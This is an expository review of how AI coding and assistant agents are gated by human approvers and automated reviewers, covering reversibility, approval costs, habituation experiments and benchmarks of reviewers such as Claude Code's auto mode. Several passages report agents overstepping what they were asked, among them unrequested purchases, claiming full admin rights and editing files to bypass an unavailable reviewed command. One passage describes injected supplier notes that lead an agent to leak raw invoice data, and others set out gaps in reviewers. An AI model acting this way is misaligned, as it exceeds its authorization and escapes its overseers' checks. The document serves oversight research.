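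Later research only partly supports the original account. Zouridis and colleagues report that some inspectors found ways to protect their discretion, and that, according to one study of Dutch agencies, software had hidden discretion instead of moving it. Automation also made decisions faster and reduced the influence of prejudice among officials, who had once given women smaller grants on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes.

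These agencies show that a line between easy and hard cases can operate for years on millions of decisions. But Bovens and Zouridis point out that this kind of automation suits laws with an if/then structure, such as a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit. It is much less suitable when the law only lists interests that an official must weigh. OpenAI's guide recommends agents for work much like that weighing, where an if/then line is hardest to write.

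### Standing permission and the appeal of undo

Tomašev and colleagues argue for drawing a line between routine and consequential tasks despite these difficulties. They propose giving agents standing permission for low-stakes, easily reversible tasks, based on facts that someone can check, such as a current safety certificate or a good record on earlier tasks. If an agent's record suddenly worsened, the system would withdraw its access automatically.

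For high-stakes work, such as healthcare or critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only when needed and only for the length of the task, with human approval where appropriate. After a failure, the system could automatically reassign a reversible task, but it would have to stop or call a person if the task was important and irreversible.

Reversibility is attractive because it reduces how much anyone needs to know in advance. If someone can restore the old names, nobody has to predict whether an agent will rename forty files correctly. A deployer can also make an action reversible by keeping a backup, which is often easier than making the action less important.

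*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility into five classes, R0 to R4. By default, its gate prompts for approval before any action in R2 to R4, while R0 and R1 actions follow the existing rules of the agent's software. An action can qualify for R1 because a saved copy exists, but the deployer must provide that copy, since the classifier does not make or restore backups. *Can You Undo It?* also states that reversibility does not replace checks on severity or authorization.

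*POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which makes sense for an action that someone could undo with an hour's work. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if no remedy exists or the remedy is too burdensome. It also distinguishes an agent's own working record, which software can always roll back to an earlier point, from changes to the outside world, which software can reverse only in part.

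### Where undo fails

Nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret. A firm can replace a leaked password, perhaps after someone has used it, but cannot replace a patient's diagnosis. A follow-up email can correct a message that a customer has read, but cannot make the customer forget it. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a snapshot before every destructive action on the agent's own system. It accepts that snapshots may not work for emails, published messages or requests to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

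A command can also delete the backups along with the data. In Wu and colleagues' dangerous project, "make clean" deletes the source code and the version history that a developer would normally use to restore it. A reviewer who classed the deletion as reversible because the code was under version control would be wrong, unless another copy existed elsewhere.

A mistake is harder to reverse once other people or systems have relied on it. In the Netherlands, a decision on child benefit also starts another agency's work on a means-tested supplement. Zouridis and colleagues found that officials could withdraw a decision but could not always delete its code from the computer system. When they couldn't delete it, they could only add a note that it was wrong.

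*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Rollback of outside effects, such as payments and deletions, is rarer still. A deployer who relies on rollback should therefore test it on consequential actions before giving an agent standing permission.

### When asking is worth the cost

A short calculation shows when an agent should ask. Let p be the chance that an action causes harm and L the loss if it does. Let q be the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and c the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the deployer pays c and still bears the harm that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + (1 − q) × p × L. Asking is cheaper when:

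q × p × L > c

Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $20,000 loss, and asking a person to review it costs $0.50. The expected loss is $2, so asking is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 25% of harmful actions. A reviewer who catches 90% saves $1.80 on average, while one who catches 10% saves only $0.20, which is less than the review costs.

The table adds two more illustrative cases: an automated reviewer that costs two cents, and a firm with a tested backup.

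| Situation | p × L | q | q × p × L | c | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive person | $2.00 | 0.9 | $1.80 | $0.50 | Yes |
| Hurried person | $2.00 | 0.1 | $0.20 | $0.50 | No |
| Automated reviewer | $2.00 | 0.5 | $1.00 | $0.02 | Yes |
| Attentive person, tested backup | $0.12 | 0.9 | $0.11 | $0.50 | No |

Under the backup row's assumptions, someone notices 95% of mistakes in time and can restore the data for $200 each time. The average loss per mistake then falls from $20,000 to $1,190. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 5% that nobody notices in time.

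Where to draw the line between routine and consequential actions therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the action. When a company replaces human approvers with an automated reviewer, it should reconsider which actions need a check, even if the agent's work stays the same. An action may still be too dangerous to allow even when asking for review isn't worthwhile. If the only available reviewer is a hurried person, the deployer may do better to block the action or make it reversible.

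Tomašev and colleagues also argue that the overhead of delegation, which includes negotiation and checking, can exceed the value of a task that is short, predictable and of little importance. They say such tasks should therefore go ahead without the full procedure.

The cost of asking includes the reviewer's time and the work lost when the reviewer wrongly blocks a harmless action. If a reviewer blocks 5% of harmless actions and each mistake costs $10, that adds about $0.50 per question. In the example above, c would double to $1, and the reviewer would have to catch at least half of the harmful actions to make asking worthwhile.

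Each extra question can also make the reviewer pay less attention to the others. Suppose someone who gets 20 such questions a day catches 90% of harmful actions, but someone who gets 100 catches only 30%. Asking 20 questions then saves $26 a day after costs, while asking 100 saves only $10. Experiments can measure the catch rate, q, but a rate measured in a short, quiet test may not apply to a busy office.

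The chance of harm is harder to measure because serious mistakes are rare. If an agent takes 10,000 similar actions without a serious mistake, the deployer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. That upper limit is still three times the rate in the example.

The rule can also justify questions about low-stakes choices when the user's preference matters. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of planning a student's weekend in a way the student dislikes, and the student would pay $5 to avoid this. The expected loss is $1.50. The student would very likely recognise a bad schedule, so q is close to 1 and a question that costs $0.50 is worth asking.

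Whether the agent should ask about the invoice marked "settled, thanks" depends on what the reviewer compares it with. If the reviewer compares it with ordinary ledger edits, one in 1,000 of those is wrong, and a mistake costs $50, then the expected loss is five cents and the agent should not ask. But a bookkeeper who read the note might see a one in five chance that the invoice was still unpaid. That would raise the expected loss to $10, and the agent should ask.

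## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people who approve agents' actions catch problems. In one, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, and in the other, they stopped about three in five of the actions an agent attempted without being told to.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ever ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

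The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, caught 937 of the same commands (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

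These testers caught six of the 116 commands that the software reviewer missed, or about 5%, so adding a person would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

The testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Even the testers' early rate was below the 25% that would justify a $0.50 question in the earlier example.

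Anthropic sells the product and published these results a week before it made auto mode the default on several plans, so it had an interest in how they came out. Its announcement gives the totals but doesn't list the commands or explain how it chose when to make the swap. The choice of timing matters because if people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop from 17% to 5% reflects who they were rather than fatigue. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side blocked in the experiment, even though a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100%.

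The testers had little to lose by deleting files in somebody else's test environment, and some may have approved the command for that reason. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful than usual. It is also unclear how expert they were. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but paid developers in a chart caption, which the developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on *Simon Willison's Weblog*. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the commands through.

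Planting one dangerous command per person gives a fairly precise average catch rate, between 12% and 16% allowing for chance, but it cannot show how much people differ. One tester in seven might catch nearly every dangerous command, in which case a company could pick its approvers from that group, or every tester might catch about one in seven, in which case picking would not help. The study is also weak evidence of how well an engineer would guard a database that she built and would have to repair. Anthropic's advice to check high-stakes production changes personally makes sense only if people do better on those changes than the testers did in the study.

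### Habituation to warnings

The decline within a session was expected, because people respond less and less to a signal that keeps repeating without consequence. Psychologists call this habituation, and researchers had measured it with security warnings long before people supervised AI agents. In one three-week field experiment, researchers had students download phone apps and told them to reject any that asked for certain risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. Although the students saw only about five permission warnings a day, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 64%. It fell less when the warning kept changing its appearance (to 76%) than when it always looked the same (to 55%).

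None of the students suffered harm from installing a risky app, so some may have learned that the warnings didn't signal real danger. An agent's user can learn the same thing from approving a few hundred prompts without harm.

*The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, found that people who grow used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced the effect. An agent's request to delete a database should therefore not use the same dialog box and button as its routine requests, such as listing a folder.

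Something similar may happen over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same period, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it, and the study had no direct measure of code quality.

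### Three ways to supervise a day

In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 participants each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

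Yan compared three designs. In the simplest, participants allowed or denied every action. Under automated review, a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. Under standing rules, participants chose in advance between "allow", "ask" and "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions with none of these consequences ran automatically.

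| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | About 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The automated reviewer in this experiment never refused an action. It allowed eight necessary actions and passed ten actions to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. So the 53.9% measures people's decisions after a model has already approved some of the harmless requests, and it cannot be compared with the 89% for Anthropic's reviewer.

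Participants let the agent complete 94.1% of the necessary actions when they had to approve each one and 96.9% with automated review. Completion was also high under standing rules, which cut the number of prompts by about two-fifths compared with approving everything. But Yan found no reliable saving in total time, because participants also had to write the rules. A longer trial might show a saving, since people write rules once and answer prompts every day.

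After statistical adjustment, participants with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than those with automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set in advance, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so the rules left most decisions to be made case by case. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four types.

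Together, these 35 people faced 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31, and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The remaining 199 triggered permission prompts, and they approved 133. So 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran had a person's explicit approval.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible. The spending rule covered both the $35 airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass nobody had requested. "Never" would have left the user without a ride, and "allow" would have bought the pass. Before the task, Yan had asked participants about two examples of each type of consequence. When a participant answered the two differently, the rule usually became "ask" (53 of 66 cases). Even in the 22 cases where a participant had answered "allow" to both or "never" to both, only half of the rules matched those answers.

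It is harder to explain why people with rules approved so much when the agent did ask. They approved 67% of the overreach actions they saw, against 40% for people who reviewed every action and 46% for those with automated review. Part of the gap could come from selection, because people who strongly opposed something could ban it in advance and never see the prompt. But selection cannot explain the whole gap, because people with rules still approved 133 of 245 actions (54%) even if every action a rule settled automatically counts as a refusal. They may have felt that their rules already covered the dangerous cases, though Yan's data cannot show this.

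The groups were small, and assignment was only partly random. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Only 16 of its 35 members came from the random stage. Without the later recruits, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the extra recruitment did not create the result, although 16 people is a small sample. Nobody's real money or messages were at risk.

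### Whose line is it?

One of the seven overreach actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Yan classed it as overreach because the user had not asked for it, but participants usually approved it. They approved the call 88% of the time when asked to approve every action, 84% of the time with automated review, and in all 31 cases when a rule required their approval. By contrast, the first two groups approved a public post about the trip only 21% and 30% of the time.

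A person who reads "call the airport to confirm your flight" and clicks "allow" has not obviously missed anything. The call was outside the original request, but the click authorizes it, and many travellers would be glad of it. "Overreach blocked" therefore partly measures how far participants shared the researcher's view of the task. Excluding the call changes the rates but not the order of the three conditions. Approval of the other six actions was 32% when every action needed approval, 40% with automated review and 61% under "ask" rules.

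Participants did not always follow the limits they had set either. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an example before the task, then faced a matching overreach action under an "ask" rule. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. Some may have reconsidered when they saw the details, since $12 of travel insurance is easier to accept than an unspecified add-on. Others may have clicked "approve" without much thought. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, which suggests that asking users how much control they feel is a poor way to check a permission system.

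### Why the catch rates differ so much

In Yan's experiment, people who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Session length explains only a little of this gap. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts and some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session.

The rarity of bad actions probably matters more. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon learned that refusing was a normal part of the job. Anthropic planted one dangerous command in a session of otherwise ordinary prompts. That is closer to real work, where users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts.

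The two groups also had different jobs. Yan told participants to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", and had already asked them about unrequested purchases, public posts and private messages. Anthropic's testers were there to code, and the prompts interrupted them. It is also easier to decide whether one wants a lounge pass than whether a shell command is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that prompts often show a command without showing its effect on files.

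*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 80 volunteers that shows how much the content of an approval prompt can matter. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent send an outside auditor "summary totals only", but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong. Each volunteer used one of four displays to judge six unsafe requests of this kind and six harmless ones.

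| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts. The further gain from arranging those facts was uncertain because only 20 people saw each display. Better prompts also took about twice as long to read. If the $0.50 cost of a question in the earlier example covers 16.3 seconds of attention, the fullest display costs about $1.02, and the net saving per question rises only from $0.40 to about $0.50. Half the requests were unsafe, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become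 the main danger where unsafe requests are rare.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user. In a test with 12 people, the new design helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Those who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right.

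### Skill, attention and timing

Skill may raise the catch rate, which supports the objection that Anthropic's testers tell us little about experts. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short Python programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the advanced group had only seven people. Frequent use of agents made no difference. Participants reviewed finished work, which allows more time than a permission prompt does. Those who fixed a defect spent 10.8 minutes on average, and those who missed one spent 5.8.

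Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

Visible failures made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, but the pattern fits habituation, with most people relaxing after one success.

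Supervision can work when people are willing to stop the agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative website designs, participants who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for the designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often did this by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, which protected them but left the work unfinished.

Asking for approval at a different moment may also help. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites with 48 participants. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they helped people much less to correct such actions once they appeared. A deployer might therefore gain more from having the user settle the plan first than from adding prompts along the way. *Oversight Has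 a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that safety is highest when the agent refers only some of its actions to the reviewer.

These findings suggest that the bookkeeper should see only a few prompts, each stating the consequence of approval. She would probably approve "Update ledger record?" without much thought. "Mark this invoice as paid? The only evidence is a typed note" gives her something to judge. But the software can write the second prompt only if it has already identified the note as weak evidence.

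## Experiments on automated reviewers of agents' actions

Researchers have tested several automated reviewers that could check the evidence behind an agent's action before it runs. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode has the most published results. It caught 89% of the commands that Anthropic planted in front of its testers, but those commands were clearly dangerous. Reviewers make many more mistakes when an action is wrong only because nobody authorized it.

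### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

The reviewer is a language model, which in March 2026 was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It mostly judges shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that permits every Python command. Otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would skip the reviewer.

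For each action, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the one under review. Anthropic's engineers left out the agent's explanations because an agent might argue convincingly for a bad action, for example by saying that the user had approved it earlier. They left out tool results mainly so that text from a file or web page could not sway the decision.

The engineers also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. When they added the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on their test set of overreach. When they gave it only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things the user had plainly requested. The combination they chose also has a drawback. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent asks to cancel job abc123, the reviewer's input doesn't show whether the agent found that ID in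 a list or made it up.

The reviewer's instructions have a fixed part and three parts that a deployer can edit: the trusted places, the forbidden effects and the allowed exceptions. The reviewer compares the agent's action with the forbidden effects, then with the exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. It has to judge what a command would do, however the agent words it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers the script's contents.

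Under the consent rule, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model outputs only "block" or "allow" and is instructed to lean towards blocking. An allowed action runs at once. If the output is "block", the model receives the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower and more expensive second stage runs only occasionally.

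A refusal goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user what to do, or ends the run if nobody is there to answer. A wrong refusal therefore usually leads to one extra attempt, and the user may never notice it.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions: harmless actions, overreach, and artificial data leaks. The harmless actions came from its employees' everyday use of Claude Code, and the overreach came from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

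| Error | Actions tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless action blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach let through | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leak let through | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged.

The 17% miss rate represents nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any overreach that neither the employee nor a later check noticed, and a model may find those cases harder to catch too.

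In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push (an upload that overwrites a project's shared history), but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to force-push. Elsewhere it treated the approval of a similar earlier action as approval of the new one. The engineers tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

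Auto mode has to let some destructive commands run, because users often want things deleted or overwritten. The reviewer therefore has to do more than recognise danger, and whether each of these commands runs depends on how it interprets the user's words.

An automated reviewer can interpret users' requests well. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer blocked it. That request was easier to interpret than "clean up the PR" because "read-only" ruled out the broader role.

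### How many mistakes to expect

The number of mistakes a reviewer makes depends on how often an agent attempts something dangerous. Anthropic's test does not measure this, so the two frequencies in the table are assumptions. The other figures come from applying the 17% and 0.4% error rates to 10,000 reviewed actions.

| | If 1% are dangerous | If 0.1% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 100 | 10 |
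| Let through | 17 | About 2 |
| Stopped | 83 | About 8 |
| Harmless actions blocked | About 40 | About 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 67% | 17% |

Given the uncertainty in the miss rate, the 17 in the first column could be anywhere from 9 to 30. At the lower prevalence, five blocks in six are false alarms. A person who received those blocks would soon learn to overrule them. Sending refusals to the agent instead avoids this.

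At the higher prevalence, the first stage alone would block about 840 harmless actions and let about seven dangerous ones through. Adding the second stage would prevent about 800 false alarms but let ten more dangerous actions through. If each false alarm costs $10, as in the earlier example, the second stage is worthwhile as long as the average dangerous action costs less than about $770.

If a false alarm costs only a five-cent retry, the break-even point falls to about $4, and the first stage alone looks better. But at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach its limit of 20 refusals after about 235 harmless actions and stop for the user, which is the kind of interruption auto mode is meant to avoid.

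The same arithmetic applies to figures from companies that use these reviewers. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. It may be, but a reviewer with a 0.4% false-positive rate would also block something in about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 reviewed actions, all of them harmless.

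OpenAI reports that the reviewer in Codex approves around 99% of the actions it receives, and that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. These figures measure convenience, not how well the reviewer identifies dangerous actions. If 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer and one that blocked 1% of requests at random would both approve 99%.

### Ambiguous requests

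Outside researchers tested auto mode on the kind of judgment that was hardest for it. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's general aim clear but often left the exact target or scope unclear. The requests involved deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. One was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", in a system that also held similarly named jobs the user had not meant. A fixed rule determined which items each request covered, based on the ticket number, the owner and the part of the system the user had named.

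In the AmPermBench benchmark, Claude Code ran each task in an isolated container with simulated commands. Across the tasks, it attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| | Unsafe actions | Let through | Safe actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the reviewer | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits, not reviewed | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

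The file edits exposed a gap in the design of auto mode, which lets the agent edit project files without review. When the agent could not find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it sometimes edited the project file that listed those jobs or files. Ji and colleagues do not regard this as evasion, since the agent used the tool it had.

How much the gap matters depends on what the files control. In the simulation, removing an entry from the list counted as deleting the item. In many real systems, changing a local list would not affect the stored data, but some companies run live servers from configuration files in a project folder, and editing those files can shut something down.

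Even on the actions it received, the reviewer missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked almost a third of the safe ones. Making it stricter or more lenient would reduce one error and increase the other. When the task involved production or shared systems instead of low-impact ones, the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, but the share of unsafe actions that ran fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Its decisions seem to have depended more on the stakes than on whether the user had given permission. It often stopped authorized restarts of production services but rarely flagged commands that deleted a single wrong branch.

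Auto mode slightly raised the share of tasks the agent finished safely, from 29.7% with no review to 32.8%. The share rose from 43.8% to 59.4% for service restarts and stayed the same or fell slightly for the other kinds of task.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% figure with Anthropic's 17%. Their tasks deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They also tested the April 2026 version of the reviewer, ran each request once and used another Claude model to label the actions. A person checked 50 of those labels and agreed with 44. The benchmark is better evidence of where the reviewer fails than of how often a typical user would be affected.

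### Supplying the missing facts

By August 2026, Anthropic had given the reviewer some of the facts it lacked in March, such as whether code is being uploaded to a public, private or trusted destination. The reviewer also receives a list of what has changed in the project before a command that could discard unsaved work. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how an organisation can name the code repositories, storage locations and web domains it trusts, so the reviewer does not have to infer them from the conversation.

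Anthropic's auto mode now treats one category of action, sending code or secrets to an outside destination, as something it should never approve, even if the user asks. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer before and after Anthropic made changes of this kind. It inserted artificial dangerous actions into records of real coding work. The share of these actions that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of examples that Anthropic never had access to, the revised reviewer caught about half of the actions the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Apollo designed these actions to be malicious, so the improvement may not carry over to an agent that misreads a well-meant request.

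### The same action with and without permission

A more direct test of consent keeps the action the same and changes only the permission. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a test, AuthorizationPairs, in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. In one scenario, an employee called Leah may approve refunds of up to $100, and a customer who has returned an item is due $75. The refund is permitted while her authority is active. In a forbidden version of such a case, someone might have withdrawn her authority, and the reviewer would have to block the same refund.

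Each of the 50 scenarios has two permitted and two forbidden versions, with the relevant policy and evidence written out. Three security specialists labelled all 200 versions independently. Jing and colleagues then used 160 versions, half of them permitted, to test eight reviewers, which did not include Claude Code's.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions allowed (of 80) | Permitted actions allowed (of 80) |
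|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with step-by-step reasoning | 0 | 80 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without such reasoning | 6 | 65 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 |

Two of the eight reviewers made no mistakes. Qwen3Guard did badly because its makers designed it to detect harmful content, and the text of a refund contains none. A company that reuses a general safety filter as a permission check may therefore get almost no protection.

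The perfect scores show that some current models can follow written permissions, but not that they always will. Even if the 80 forbidden cases were independent, a model with a true miss rate of nearly 4% could have made no errors on them. Groups of four cases shared a scenario, so the true rate could be higher still.

The second, harder part of the benchmark contained 1,215 access requests under policies written in formal notation, with chains of roles and permissions to follow. Qwen3.5-27B answered 99.1% correctly. It wrongly approved only one request, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. GPT-OSS Safeguard's accuracy fell to 84.2%, mostly because it refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests.

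Jing and colleagues added a second reviewer and required both models to approve each request. This blocked Bob's request, the last remaining error, but it also blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had allowed on its own. Whether the second reviewer is worthwhile depends on what Bob could find in the folder.

Counting only the forbidden actions that a reviewer blocks can also miss a fault in the reviewer. In one trial, Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to give its decision together with a structured list of evidence. It blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but 58 of those blocks happened only because the software could not read its answer. The same fault blocked most of the 80 permitted actions, and only ten went ahead. Once the software enforced the correct format, 71 permitted actions went ahead and all the forbidden ones were still blocked.

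The reviewer's job is easier in AuthorizationPairs than in daily work, because each case is a single decision and the model is given the evidence. In an office, Leah's limit might be in an old email or in her manager's memory.

### Labelling tools in advance

A reviewer can classify each tool once, rather than judge each action, and apply the user's rules to the result. Yan built such a labeller alongside the experiment on standing rules, but the experiment used labels Yan fixed in advance. A language model reads a tool's name, description and accepted inputs, then records whether the tool can spend, send, delete and so on. If the user has chosen "never" for deletion, the software blocks every tool labelled as able to delete.

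Yan compared the model's labels for 120 tools with those of three people. Simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user lowered the rate of missed tools to 11% but raised the rate of wrongly stopped tools to 7%. The improvement was small because only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

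Some labels also changed between runs. Yan selected ten difficult tools and ten clear ones and had the model classify each ten times. The action label changed for half of the difficult tools and none of the clear ones. The full set was chosen to include many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so results might be better on an ordinary collection.

If a labeller overlooks that a tool can delete, and the software saves the incorrect label, the user's "never" rule fails every time the agent calls that tool, whereas a reviewer that misjudges one deletion may still catch the next. However, a person can check 120 labels in an afternoon, and nobody can check thousands of separate actions that quickly. Yan concludes that the labeller is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

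Even a perfect label would not help with "make clean", because what that command deletes depends on the project.

### Judging effects instead of commands

Wu and colleagues designed CAPER for such commands. It runs each one in a sandbox with the network switched off and records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which outside addresses it tried to contact. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. CAPER keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise, it undoes them and gives the agent the reason.

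Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks. SABER contains 682 coding tasks in which the obvious way to do the work can cause harm, such as deleting data or exposing a password. YoloFS-Ext contains 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also damages another file. Each of these 102 tasks has a harmless version with the same request and command.

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
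|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| YoloFS, where the agent undoes its own mistakes | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code's reviewer, on an OpenAI model | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

None of the six existing systems in the comparison had a harm rate below 14.8% on SABER or 35.3% on YoloFS-Ext.

For the third row, Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's rules and instructions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the result does not measure Anthropic's product as customers use it. The comparison with the fourth row is fairer, because both rows used Claude Code, the same agent and the same reviewing model. Replacing the built-in reviewer with CAPER cut harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on the benchmark with hidden damage, but only from 14.8% to 10.0% on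 SABER.

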